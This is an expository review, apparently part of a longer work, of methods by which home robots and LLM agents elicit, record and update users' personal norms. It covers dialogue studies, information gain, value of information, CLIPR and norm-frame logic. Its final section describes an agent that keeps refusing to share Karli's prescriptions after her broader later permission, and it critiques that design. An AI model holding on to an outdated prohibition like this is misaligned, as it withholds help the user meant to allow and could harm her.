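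### Open questions, lists and scenarios

A robot that has chosen a case can still let the person answer freely or offer a list. Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2025), in *Why don't you do what you said you would?*, compared these options in an experiment with 234 people, whom they recruited online. Each person told a text chatbot about a health goal and three situations in which it might be hard to keep. The chatbot then discussed one of these situations, chosen at random, in one of three ways:

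- In exploratory dialogues it asked four open questions: which factors influenced the person's choice, why that was important, what feeling it gave them, and why.
- In focused dialogues it asked three open questions, about the social aspects of the situation, its context and the person's values, and defined each term.
- In structured-choice dialogues it asked the same three questions but supplied lists of answers, such as the weather, how often the person saw the others involved, or self-respect.

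The exploratory version imitates a laddering interview, in which an interviewer keeps asking why in order to get from a feature of a situation to its consequences and from there to a value. At the end of every dialogue the chatbot summed up the person's reasons, and the person rated how accurate and complete the summary was. They also filled in questionnaires about the conversation and their feelings. The average ratings were:

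| Dialogue | Experience (1–7) | Accuracy (1–5) | Completeness (1–5) | Authentic pride (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 4.13 | 4.03 | 4.12 | 2.57 |
| Focused | 4.37 | 4.06 | 4.17 | 2.89 |
| Structured choice | 4.41 | 3.96 | 3.78 | 2.90 |

People who chose from lists thought the summary less complete than people who had the focused dialogue, by 0.39 points or about half a standard deviation. Accuracy hardly differed. Exploratory questions didn't make the summary seem any more complete than focused ones did, and people rated the conversation 0.24 points lower, about a quarter of a standard deviation. (In their conclusion, Chen and colleagues write that exploratory questions also reduced completeness, but their results show no such difference.)

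The researchers suggest that people liked the exploratory dialogue less because it took more time and effort. That may be right, but they didn't measure time or effort, and the focused dialogue also used open questions without a similar drop in how much people liked it.

People with a degree rated their experience of the focused dialogue higher than that of the exploratory one (4.42 vs. 4.02), while people who had finished only high school rated the exploratory dialogue higher (4.43 vs. 4.25). This pattern needs another test, because only 17 people with a high school education had the exploratory dialogue, and the researchers found the pattern after merging the education levels into two groups. Still, it's a reason not to assume that everyone dislikes open why-questions.

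The shame and guilt people reported didn't differ significantly between the dialogues and depended mainly on how prone to shame they were in general. But people felt less authentic pride, the kind that goes with a sense of accomplishment, after the exploratory dialogue than after the focused one.

The chatbot probed for reasons in all three versions, and the researchers measured emotions only afterwards. The experiment therefore can't show whether probing itself makes people feel guilty, so it doesn't refute the focus group findings.

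For learning norms, the content of the answers may matter more than the ratings. The researchers marked which open answers contained new information and what it was about. When the chatbot asked which factors had influenced the choice, 6% of the answers with new information mentioned anything social, compared with 48% when it asked about social aspects by name. Mentions of context rose from 13% to 27% when the chatbot asked about context by name. Pieter's rule depends on who is in the room. A robot that asks him a general question may never learn this, so it should ask who was there.

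Lists have a different weakness, which is that a robot can end up with a neat answer that makes no sense. One participant, for example, picked "contact frequency" as a reason they might miss the gym when ill. Chen and colleagues propose using a list to guide people and an open question for whatever the list leaves out. A list alone is enough for Joan's choice between speech and a chime, but the robot also needs the open question for Pieter's rule, because its list may leave out some of his exceptions.

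A robot can also describe a scenario and ask for a reaction. For a bachelor's thesis at Delft, Voorneveld (2023), in *The Accuracy of an Audio Interface Designed for Value Elicitation*, tried this aloud with 15 people and four scenarios about health. No robot took part, and the experimenter typed in what people said to avoid errors in speech recognition. Participants rated how each option affected each value, from very negative (−10) to very positive (+10). They did so once in general and once in a particular context, and the program stored the difference. If someone thought that drinking water was slightly good for their enjoyment in general (+5) but very bad for it at a party (−10), the effect of the party was

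$$w_{\text{party}} = r_{\text{at party}} - r_{\text{general}} = -10 - 5 = -15$$

This separates a person's usual view from the exception, which is useful for a rule like Pieter's, but it takes a lot of questions. Two drinks and three values require 12, and by the same arithmetic the four scenarios require 56.

Afterwards, participants looked at diagrams of their answers and corrected whatever seemed wrong. They changed 3.6 ratings on average, but one person made 25 of the 54 changes and six people made none. Few corrections could mean that the model was accurate or that people didn't look hard. They made the most changes in a scenario about "nutritious" and "processed" food, which some had found vague. For the scenarios about drinks and exercise, the program had asked each person for their own example and used it in the questions. A robot could do the same by asking about Joan's sister instead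 of "a guest".

In *Contextualised Value Model*, a master's thesis at Delft, Saveur (2024) gave a robot a memory for values that depend on context. For instance, someone might put honesty first at work but kindness first with friends. The thesis is part of a project to support the health and well-being of Dutch primary school children. In an experiment with 54 people, the robot discussed everyday scenarios using either the values it had learned or a random set.

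Saveur reports that the conversation was personal and relevant when the robot remembered people's real values. Remembering them made no significant difference to how likeable or intelligent people found the robot, or to how aware they became of their own values. The comparison with random values is also weak, because a robot that attributes the wrong values to people may do worse than one that remembers nothing.

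### At set-up or when the case arises

None of these studies compared asking in advance with asking on the spot. The robot has to ask in advance about the behaviours left open, such as telling Joan's daughter about a missed dose. Asking early also suits facts that rarely change. Chen and colleagues suggest that an agent ask about lasting constraints, such as a health condition, at the start and about particular situations later.

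In a long interview on the first day, Pieter would have to judge situations he has never faced, and people don't always act as they predict. The 234 people in the online experiment were also describing difficulties they expected, so their answers may not match the reasons they would give after skipping a run.

When a case arises, the person knows the details, but other people may be listening. If the robot asks Pieter at the table whether it may remind him about his pills, the question itself breaks his rule. The robot should follow the default during dinner and ask once the guest has left, while he still remembers the evening.

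Participants in the focus groups preferred the agent to begin the conversation, as long as the user could also add something. They thought the right moment depended on the situation and on how serious the outcome was. They disagreed about how often the agent should ask. One wanted it to ask about exercise every time, even when they were tired, while another wanted it to move the session to a better day without asking. Because people differ on this, the robot could ask early on how often they want to be asked.

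Participants also found it weird when the agent asked whether a lapse was a one-off. A robot needs this information, because "not tonight" and "never" require different rules. It might do better to ask, "Shall I do that every time?", which sounds more like an offer of help than a question about the person's behavior, though none of these studies tested that wording.

### When to ask why

Reasons help the robot extend a rule to new cases, but people soon run out of them. In the exploratory dialogues, 83% of answers to the first question contained new information, compared with 27% of answers to the last "Why is that?". About 15% of the responses explained why the person had set the goal, although the question was meant to find out why they might not keep it. If the robot just asks Pieter "Why?" after he has mentioned pills and company, he may explain why he takes the pills.

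Chen and colleagues also looked at which topics followed one another. People rarely brought up values when asked about their feelings, but values were the most common topic when the chatbot then asked why they felt that way. People who first mentioned a norm or obligation went on to a value 40% of the time when the chatbot asked why it was important. People who first mentioned a practical obstacle more often moved on to practical consequences. Based on these patterns, the researchers recommend starting with obstacles and preferences and leaving values until late in the conversation. The study had about 75 people spread over many topics, so some of these percentages must be based on a handful of answers. But the recommended order fits the focus groups, where participants disliked conversations about values.

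The best time for a robot to ask why is when the answer could change what it does. In an example from one of Abbo and Belpaeme's participants, one person tells the robot to clean the table and another tells it not to. The robot asks the second person why, and he says he wants to drink another glass of water. The robot can then leave his glass and clean the rest. If Joan asks for speech instead of a chime, the robot can comply without asking why.

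The wording of the question also matters. According to work on librarians' interviews with readers, cited by Chen and colleagues, a bare "why" can provoke unhelpful or even hostile replies. Chen and colleagues recommend neutral phrasing with some context. The robot could tell Pieter why it is asking: "I'd like to know which visitors this applies to. What would bother you about it?" If he would rather not explain, the robot should follow his rule anyway.

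### When the robot asks aloud

Speech could change several of these results. A list of values is easy to scan on a screen but hard to keep in mind while a robot reads it out, so some of Voorneveld's participants would have preferred text or graphics. Others liked speech, and some thought it would suit people with dyslexia or older people who aren't used to technology. Participants gave the system 76.7 out of 100 for usability, above the usual average of 68, but only 43 on whether they would like to use it often.

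Four parallel student projects tested the same scenarios with text or graphics, and their participants made between 0.8 and 5.3 corrections on average, compared with 3.6 for speech. The projects also differed in wording and procedure, so these averages don't show which medium works best.

A robot's presence might make people feel more judged. Abbo and Belpaeme point out that people readily attribute intentions to social robots, and Chen and colleagues suspect that dialogue alone can make a text agent seem like somebody with opinions about the user. A robot that turns to face Pieter and asks for his reasons may seem more critical than a chatbot, or a friendly voice may soften the question. Age could also matter. Only 3% of the people in the online experiment were 55 or older, and many people who need pill reminders are older than that.

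A speaking robot can also mishear. Voorneveld's experiment avoided this problem by using a typist, but in a noisy kitchen the robot could miss the "don't" in "don't tell my sister". Before acting on each rule, it should read the rule back to the person, in this case while the sister isn't there.

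## Choosing the next question and knowing when to stop

A robot that asks about everything will soon tire Joan and Pieter, and many of their answers won't change what it does. It has to pick questions worth their time, and at some point stop asking and act on what it has learned. One method is to list the norms a person might hold, give each a probability and calculate the value of asking each question. Another is to let an LLM use its own judgment to choose questions and decide when to stop.

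### Updating after an answer

Suppose the robot has just arrived and doesn't know whether Joan wants to be interrupted when a guest is present. It considers three candidate norms: never interrupt (probability 0.5), interrupt only for medicine (0.3), and interrupt whenever it has something to tell her (0.2). These probabilities could come from the same sources as the default norms, such as the answers of similar users.

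The robot asks, "May I remind you about your medicine when you have a guest?" Joan will say no if she holds the first norm and yes if she holds either of the others. Bayes' rule turns her answer *y* to the question *q* into a new probability for each norm *n*:

$$P(n \mid y, q) = \frac{P(y \mid n, q)\,P(n)}{\sum_{m} P(y \mid m, q)\,P(m)}$$

The robot multiplies the norm's old probability by how likely the answer would be if Joan held that norm. It then divides by the total for all the candidates, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. If the robot mishears one answer in ten, a "yes" no longer rules out the first norm:

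| Candidate norm | Before asking | After a clear "yes" | After a "yes", with 10% of answers misheard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never interrupt | 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Only for medicine | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Always interrupt | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

The robot can repeat the calculation after every answer, as long as each answer is a separate piece of evidence. For example, if it asks twice in the same noisy kitchen, it may just make the same mistake both times.

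### How much a question would reveal

To compare questions before asking them, the robot needs a measure of its uncertainty. The usual one is entropy:

$$H(N) = -\sum_{n} P(n)\log_2 P(n)$$

The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Joan's three candidates start with an entropy of 1.49 bits. The expected information gain of a question is the amount by which the robot expects the answer to reduce this number. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, give two equivalent ways to calculate it:

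$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(N) - \sum_{y} P(y \mid q)\,H(N \mid y, q) = H(Y \mid q) - \sum_{n} P(n)\,H(Y \mid n, q)$$

The version on the right is easier to use. It takes the robot's uncertainty about the answer *Y* and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the robot already knew Joan's norm. If her answers are clear, no uncertainty would remain, so a question's value is just the robot's uncertainty about the answer. Joan is equally likely to say yes or no about medicine, so that question is worth 1 bit. A question about phone messages is worth 0.72 bits, because the probability that she would say yes is only 0.2. The robot should therefore ask about medicine.

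If the robot mishears 10% of answers, it has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which answer it will hear, even when it knows the norm. This reduces the gain from the medicine question to about 0.53 bits and the gain from the phone question to 0.36 bits.

The subtraction also rules out questions whose answers are unpredictable but wouldn't help the robot learn what it needs to know. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of asking about ice cream to learn someone's taste in films. A robot could make a subtler version of this mistake by asking Joan, "May I interrupt for something important?" She might say yes under any of the three norms, depending on what she counts as important. According to Choudhury and colleagues, earlier systems for LLMs generally left the subtraction out. In their experiment on film preferences, a version without it did no better than telling the LLM to ask a good question.

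Guessing games offer some evidence that information gain is a useful measure. In *GuessingGame* (2025), one LLM tries to identify a hidden object by questioning another. An increase of one standard deviation in information gain was associated with a 43% shorter expected game length.

### Asking or acting

Information gain treats all mistakes alike, but Joan may mind some much more than others. The value of information takes this into account by measuring how much an answer would improve the robot's next decision. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use it to decide when an LLM agent should ask its user a question. If *L*(*a*, *n*) is the loss from taking action *a* when the person holds norm *n*, the value of a question is

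$$\text{VoI}(q) = \min_a \sum_n P(n)\,L(a,n) \;-\; \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,\min_a \sum_n P(n \mid y,q)\,L(a,n)$$

The value of a question is the expected loss of the best action now, minus the expected loss of the best action after the answer. Dong and colleagues use gains instead of losses. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the penalty for asking it. If no question's value exceeds its penalty, the agent acts.

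Suppose Joan has clearly answered yes about medicine, and a phone message arrives while her guest is at the table. The rule "only for medicine" now has a probability of 0.6, and "always interrupt" has 0.4. Suppose also that a wrong interruption has a loss of 5 and a message wrongly withheld has a loss of 1. Delivering the message then has an expected loss of 0.6 × 5 = 3, and withholding it has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. A clear answer about phone messages would remove that 0.4, so the question is worth asking only if its burden on Joan, measured on the same scale, is less than 0.4.

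That figure covers a single message. If the robot will remember the answer and ten such messages are likely to come, the answer is worth 4. The question will also bother Joan less once the guest has gone, so the robot should withhold tonight's message and ask her later.

The robot needs the losses assigned to mistakes, such as a wrong interruption, only to decide how to act while it doesn't know whether Joan has the norm. Once she has told it not to interrupt with phone messages, it should obey without weighing losses, so her norm isn't treated as a preference with a large weight.

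The two measures can rank questions differently. If Joan has not answered anything yet and the only decision ahead is about a phone message, the medicine question still yields 1 bit, but its value is zero because the robot would withhold the message whichever answer it got. The phone question yields fewer bits but has a value of 0.2. The medicine question becomes the better one when Joan also has pills due. Its value is then 0.5, against 0.4 for the phone question, even if a missed reminder is no worse than a missed message.

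Mishearing also reduces the value of a question more than the information it provides. If the robot is sure of Joan's first answer but has a 10% chance of mishearing her answer about phone messages, the information gain falls by about half, from 0.97 to 0.51 bits, while the value falls from 0.4 to 0.06. With these losses, the robot should deliver a message only when it's more than five-sixths sure that Joan allows it, and a "yes" that it might have misheard raises its confidence just past that threshold. The robot would do better to read her answer back to her than to look for a better question.

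Dong and colleagues tested their rule on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, recommending flights and shopping online. A correct animal earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis 10, so the agent had more reason to keep asking questions before a diagnosis. They compared the rule with asking a fixed number of questions, with letting the LLM decide whether it was confident enough to stop, and with asking until the LLM's stated confidence passed a threshold. They had to tune that threshold by hand for each task. Their rule needed no tuning and matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty per question. However, they set the penalties themselves, and a robot would have to find out how much a question bothers Joan.

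### Letting a language model ask

Most conversational systems don't do these calculations. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) introduced an approach called GATE in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. In GATE, an LLM interviews the user and then predicts their decisions from the transcript. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to ask questions that were informative but easy to answer. One version invented examples for the person to judge, another asked yes-or-no questions, and a third asked open-ended ones.

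The researchers recruited 388 people for experiments on three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Each person spent five minutes either talking to GPT-4, writing a description of what they wanted or, for the articles, labelling existing examples. Everyone then made decisions about a separate set of cases, and the researchers measured the probability GPT-4 assigned to each person's actual choices.

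Interviews led to better final predictions than written descriptions in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions on all three subjects, though the sample was too small to establish this for the moral one. People found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less so. In the email task, one participant showed why a description may fail by writing that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepting one ending in .edu. Li and colleagues did not give the interviewer an explicit measure of its uncertainty, leaving that to later work.

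Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, developed this approach into a system called CLIPR, which writes down what it has learned as rules. It works as follows:

1. CLIPR receives about ten examples of requests the robot will face, each with several possible actions. The examples don't reveal which action the user would prefer.
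2. An LLM acting as moderator looks for differences between the actions that might matter to the user, such as whether a drink is hot or cold, and that the conversation hasn't yet settled.
3. It asks about one of these, adds the answer to the transcript and looks again. Its instructions set a maximum number of messages and tell it not to repeat itself.
4. When it judges that it has learned enough, it adds an agreed marker to its message and the interview ends.
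5. The LLM turns the transcript into a numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold; never hot."
6. For each new request, an LLM reads the rules and picks an action from a list.

CLIPR can also start asking again. It keeps a record of how often its decisions were right, and considers a new question when the latest batch falls well below the average:

$$\mu - \text{acc} > \alpha\,\sigma$$

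Here acc is the accuracy of the latest batch, while μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the accuracies so far. The researchers mostly set α to 1.5. With a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 8 points, CLIPR would consider asking when a batch fell below 68%. It adopts revised rules only if they do at least as well as the current ones on the decisions it has made since the last revision. This check matters when answers are misleading. When a simulated user contradicted its own preferences, CLIPR accepted only 8 of 33 proposed revisions.

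Hyk and Saisubramanian compared CLIPR with eight baselines. Two of them had no information about the user's preferences beyond the request or unanswered examples. One saw examples with the right answers, and another, TidyBot, summarised such examples into rules. The others were GATE, two versions of CIPHER (which learns from the user's corrections) and a planning method. The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched the user's preferences, averaged over four LLMs:

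| Task | CLIPR | Best baseline | GATE | Request only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen requests | 83.3 | 82.8 (examples with answers) | 64.0 | 50.3 |
| Tidying a house | 47.8 | 44.4 (CIPHER) | 33.8 | 28.0 |
| Fetching objects | 67.1 | 60.3 (GATE) | 60.3 | 30.8 |

Another LLM played the users in these tests. It followed a fixed profile and was instructed never to invent a preference. The researchers acknowledge that the tests show whether a method can recover a known profile, but not whether the profiles resemble real people.

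In a separate study, 30 people aged 18 to 30 each tried CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER. CLIPR and GATE could ask up to five questions about kitchen preferences. On familiar kinds of request, CLIPR made the right decision 84.0% of the time, GATE 69.5% and CIPHER 61.4%. On unfamiliar ones, the difference between CLIPR (87.3%) and GATE (85.3%) was not significant. Participants rated CLIPR as less effort, and 29 of the 30 agreed that its rules described their preferences accurately.

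That agreement is encouraging, but the accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Hyk and Saisubramanian used a "fixed preference profile" across the methods and don't make clear whether it was each participant's own. On the same requests, CLIPR scored about ten points higher with a simulated user than with the real participants. With the simulated user, GATE could ask up to 15 questions, and it got every familiar request right. Writing rules may therefore help most when the conversation is short.

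CLIPR's headline result, that it needed up to 96% fewer LLM calls than CIPHER, also doesn't measure how much effort it saves the user. LLM calls take no effort from Joan, but giving feedback does, and CLIPR assumes that the user will say after each decision whether it was right.

### Whether language models ask the right questions

In CLIPR, the moderator decides when it has learned enough, but that judgment may be unreliable. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) had 21 LLMs question simulated users about how they wanted something explained, for example with how much jargon or reassurance. The models could take up to five turns but asked about 1.5 questions on average. In 29% of model-task pairings, the personalised explanation suited the user worse than a generic one. Models that asked more questions tended to do better, but when the researchers set the number of questions themselves,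 raising it improved results on social reasoning and worsened them on mathematics.

Newer models have similar trouble. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models problems with a known number of missing facts. In the logic problems, models such as GPT-5 almost always noticed that something was missing. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it, and across the tests they often stopped asking too early. A poor first question did little harm if the model kept asking. Models also often learned more by spreading their questions over several turns than by asking them all at once, which suits a spoken conversation.

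The models were better at narrowing down the possibilities than at telling the last few apart. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a geographical guessing game, where information gain was highest in the early turns and fell as fewer candidates remained. If this carries over to norms, an LLM would quickly learn that Joan accepts some interruptions but then have trouble finding out which ones.

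A question can also be informative without affecting the decision. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Questions to Decisions* with 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which the user knew facts that the LLM didn't. Only some of these facts changed the best plan, though the others sounded just as important. For example, one van's early return time changed the best routes, while another van's did not. Four LLMs uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't, so they were only slightly better than a questioner that couldn't tell the two kinds apart.

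Tang and colleagues scored each fact by how badly even the safest plan could turn out if the planner didn't know whether the fact was true. A robot could apply the same measure to Joan's phone messages. Withholding them is the safest choice and can lose at most 1, so the question scores 1. The measure doesn't require probabilities, which is useful when the robot has no reliable ones, but a very unlikely norm counts as much as a likely one.

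The study also gives a reason to be cautious about simulated users. Tang and colleagues collected 79 sessions with 19 people, who answered the LLM's questions and rejected bad plans. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. Joan may likewise say "No, not like that" without saying what the robot did wrong.

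These studies used puzzles, explanations and timetables, and none of them tested personal norms.

### Combining a list with a conversation

Explicit probabilities let a designer inspect why the robot stops asking questions, but they cover only the norms on its list. Suppose Joan welcomes every interruption except while she's saying grace, and that norm isn't on the list. She says yes to interruptions about medicine and phone messages, so the robot becomes certain that she always wants it to interrupt. More questions of the same kind would never correct it, because her actual norm starts at zero and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero.

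An LLM can ask Joan whether there's anything else it should know, and it can understand an answer about grace even if nobody had listed that topic in advance. But it has no dependable measure of its own uncertainty. Choudhury and colleagues found that LLMs were overconfident about a few possibilities and often proposed ones that contradicted earlier answers. Both problems got worse as the conversation went on.

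In the BED-LLM system, an LLM suggests possible answers to the puzzle and questions to ask. The program then discards any answer that conflicts with what the user has said, gives the rest equal probability and chooses the question with the highest expected information gain.

They tested it on 20 Questions, again with an LLM answering. Across 100 animals, GPT-4o succeeded 45% of the time when it made up its own questions, 70% when it chose from the system's candidate questions, and 93% when the program calculated which candidate was best. Without the step that discards contradictions, success fell to 25%, so the calculation is of little use if it starts from the LLM's raw beliefs. The system also improved film recommendations for 200 simulated users after five multiple-choice questions, though plain prompting was more competitive there.

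A robot could learn norms in the same way, with two changes. If it has evidence about what most people want, it should use that to set the starting probabilities instead of making them equal. It should also reserve some probability for "something else". Suppose it reserves 0.1, scales down the probabilities of the three listed norms to match, and assumes that a person with an unlisted norm is equally likely to answer yes or no. After Joan says yes to both questions, the probability of "something else" rises slightly to 0.12, and the robot still has some reason to ask about exceptions. If she says no to medicine and yes to phone messages, perhaps because she considers only her health private, none of the listed norms fits. All the probability moves to "something else", and the robot should ask her an open question.

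## Recording answers as rules and updating them

Pieter has now told the robot that it shouldn't interrupt when he has company, that a chime is fine, and that the nurse may hear about his pills. The robot needs a record of these answers that it can check quickly and change when he changes his mind. It can't rely on searching past conversations before each dinner, because it promised to delete the recordings and because they wouldn't show which of two conflicting statements applies.

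### Three forms of user model

The simplest user model is a list of sentences, such as the numbered rules that CLIPR writes. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave a robot arm a slightly more orderly version, in which each user has a text file with labelled entries, such as "diet: vegetarian", grouped under headings. Standing prohibitions have their own headings. An LLM reads the files before it plans anything.

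The LLM writes down lasting preferences as people state them. After each task, a second program searches the conversation for any the LLM missed, with instructions to leave out temporary wishes. When a user called Bob said that he takes his charger everywhere and had to leave by five that day, the system added the charger habit to his file but not the departure time. A new value replaces the old one under the same label.

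To test this, Wang and colleagues told the robot about a user's diet, restarted the program and asked only for a sandwich. The robot chose all 24 steps correctly. After the user revised the diet in another conversation, it chose 20 of 24 correctly.

Replacing the old value works for a diet, because a person usually has only one. But Pieter's remark about the nurse is an exception to his rule about company, and if the robot stores both under "interruptions", the exception will replace the rule. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a memory that stores sentences about what a user knows of the robot. A new sentence replaces an old one when their meanings are close enough on a numerical measure. This removes duplicates, but a memory like this could also replace a rule with its exception, because the two concern the same subject and may score as similar.

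A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as "Pieter – forbids – interruption". Norm frames go further and give every rule the same slots, so that a program can apply logic to them. The three forms differ in what they let the robot do:

| | Plain text | Knowledge graph | Norm frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | An LLM has to judge whether the lines agree | A program can search the links and find contradictions that somebody has defined | A program can work out whether the recorded rules permit an act |
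| Explain | The robot can quote a line, but can't prove that the line decided its action | The robot can list the links it followed | The robot can name the statement that decided the case and those it overrode |
| Delete | Removing a line is easy, but other lines may repeat it | The robot must also remove any links it derived from the deleted one | The robot removes the statement and works out its conclusions again |

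Plain text also doesn't specify how strictly the robot must follow each line. The robot system in *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) keeps preferences and instructions in text files, but its planner uses them only as background, alongside what the robot currently perceives and its safety limits. This works for a note about where the mugs are, since somebody may have moved them. A prohibition needs more protection, because a planner that may weigh Pieter's rule against other things may also override it.

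### From conversation to knowledge graph

Chen's dissertation includes a prototype that builds a knowledge graph from conversation. Chen, Baez Santamaria and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Support Systems for Lifestyle Change*, give a shorter account of the same system, which advises people with type 2 diabetes. It has five parts:

1. A dialogue program with hand-written rules asks the user questions.
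2. An extraction program turns the answers into triples, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. When a user called Pedro says "I love walking", it records *Pedro – like – walking*.
3. A user graph stores the triples along with Pedro's health data, values and circumstances. A formal vocabulary, called an ontology, defines the kinds of things that the graph can contain.
4. A second graph holds medical knowledge, such as which treatments suit which patients.
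5. A reasoning engine compares the two graphs. If Pedro's health data show that he needs more exercise, it settles on exercise first and then uses his preferences to choose between, say, the gym and a walk with his family.

The design also allows the engine to ask for more information or hold back its advice until it knows more.

A single triple can't also record the circumstances in which a rule applies. *Pieter – forbids – interruption* doesn't mention company, so a robot that followed it would never interrupt him. The prototype therefore uses named graphs, which label a group of triples so that other triples can describe the whole group. A robot could then record that Pieter's rule applies when he has company, and that he stated it on 3 March after a dinner with friends.

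The extraction program also has to choose a predicate. "I'd rather you didn't talk while people are here" could be recorded as "dislikes" or "forbids". The reasoning engine receives only the chosen predicate, so it can't detect that the sentence was ambiguous. Keeping Pieter's own words beside the triple would let him, or a later program, correct a wrong choice.

Visitors to a 2024 conference could talk to the prototype and watch it update its graphs. This shows that the parts work together, but Chen left testing across different users to later work, so we don't know how often the extraction program gets people's answers right. The prototype's engine first selects ways of giving help on medical grounds, and the prototype then uses the user's preferences to choose between them. A robot that must obey personal norms would have to check Pieter's prohibitions before it selected anything.

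### Norm frames and conflicts

Olson and colleagues designed a record that can do this check. They write each piece of normative testimony as a norm frame with four parts, and use logic to estimate the person's normative belief from the frames. Karli's statement that the agent may share her prescriptions with her husband becomes:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Norm |
| Context | A certain person is Karli's husband |
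| Behaviour | The agent reveals one of Karli's prescriptions to that person |
| Evaluation | Optional |

The evaluation can also be "obligatory" or "impermissible". The program stores the frame among Karli's own norms and records when she stated it. The norm is active whenever its context is true, and it covers every act that fits the behaviour. For example, this one covers telling her husband about a heart medicine or a cough syrup.

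People rarely list all their exceptions in advance, so their statements come into conflict. Two norms conflict when their evaluations are inconsistent and both can be active at once. There are three types of conflict, depending on how the behaviours are related:

- In a direct conflict, the behaviours are the same. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, give the example of someone who says that you must help cook on Monday, then that you can't help cook in the morning. The two statements clash on Monday morning.
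- In an indirect conflict, one behaviour is a special case of the other. Your sister told you weeks ago not to help her cook, and now she asks you to help with the vegetables.
- In an intersecting conflict, the behaviours overlap but each also covers acts that the other doesn't. Sharing Karli's medical records and upsetting her husband overlap in this way, because some disclosures would upset him and most wouldn't.

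The agent also needs an assumption about acts that nobody has mentioned. Olson and colleagues call it prohibitive closure when the agent treats an act as forbidden unless it can infer permission, and permissive closure when it treats an act as permitted unless it can infer a prohibition. They recommend prohibitive closure for sensitive acts, such as sharing personal information, and permissive closure for simple ones, such as walking. A robot in Pieter's home could assume that it may cross the room but may not tell visitors about his health.

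### Inferring what a person permits

Under prohibitive closure, the agent infers that Karli permits an act if she has stated a permission that is active and covers the act, and no active prohibition defeats it. Obligations count as permissions here. A prohibition defeats a permission in either of two cases:

1. Karli stated the prohibition later, and it covers everything that the permission covers.
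2. The prohibition covers the act in question, but doesn't cover everything that the permission covers. In this case the order of the statements is irrelevant.

We can combine the two exceptions into one condition. Let $B_p$ be the set of acts that the permission covers and $B_f$ the set that the prohibition covers, and let $t_p$ and $t_f$ be the times at which Karli stated them. If both norms cover the act, the permission prevails only when

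$$B_p \subseteq B_f \quad \text{and} \quad t_p > t_f$$

A permission overrides a prohibition only if it came later and covers nothing that the prohibition doesn't. This favours prohibitions more than the rules of thumb other systems often use, which give priority to the most specific norm, the most recent one or the one from the highest authority.

Olson and colleagues illustrate the rule with four examples:

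1. Karli says, "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking." She has stated no prohibition, so the agent may now tell him, but it still keeps the rest of her medical information to itself. If she had previously said, "Do not share my medical records", the result would be the same, because her permission is both later and narrower.
2. Karli says, "You must share my health conditions with my children", and later, "Do not share my medical records." The prohibition is later and covers everything that her first statement covered. The agent may no longer tell even her children.
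3. Karli says, "You may share my medical records" and "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking." The permission reaches far beyond the prohibition, so it can't override it. The agent may share her records, except for telling her husband about her prescriptions. Reversing the two statements changes nothing.
4. Karli says, "You may share my medical records" and "Do not upset my husband." Neither behaviour contains the other, so the prohibition prevails where they overlap. The agent may share her records as long as doing so doesn't upset him, and again the order is irrelevant.

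Under permissive closure, the agent instead checks for an active prohibition. Only a later permission that is no broader than the prohibition can make an exception to it. The last three examples have the same results, and so does the first if Karli has already said, "Do not share my medical records." But if she has stated no prohibition, the agent may share all her medical information.

Under either assumption, the agent never concludes that Karli both permits and forbids the same act. Under prohibitive closure this is true by definition, since "forbidden" just means that the agent couldn't infer permission. The agent's conclusions are therefore consistent, but they may still differ from what Karli actually permits and forbids.

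The rule also turns obligations into permissions. When Karli says that the agent *must* tell her children about her health, the agent infers only that it may, and nothing prompts it to tell them. If Joan says, "You must tell my daughter when I've missed two doses", she wants the robot to act, and it would need a separate mechanism to do so.

Permissions, in contrast, can be too broad. A permission covers every act that fits its description, so "You may remind me about my pills" would also allow a reminder at full volume at three in the morning. Joan would have to forbid this herself, or the robot would need a default norm against it.

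### When an old prohibition outlives its purpose

The third example has a troubling consequence when the prohibition comes first. Suppose Karli quarrels with her husband in March and tells the agent not to reveal her prescriptions to him. In June, after they have made up, she says, "You may share my medical records," but the agent still refuses to tell him what the prescriptions are.

This caution makes sense because people who give a broad permission don't think of everybody it includes, and Karli may have had a new doctor in mind. The agent also can't take back what it has told her husband, but if it was wrong to refuse, it can easily tell him later.

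However, Karli may have meant to lift the old prohibition, and she may not find out that she failed. If she falls ill and her husband asks which medicines she takes, the robot's refusal to answer could harm her. She can lift the prohibition by saying, "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking", because this permission is newer than the prohibition and no broader. But she would have to remember that the prohibition was still in force.

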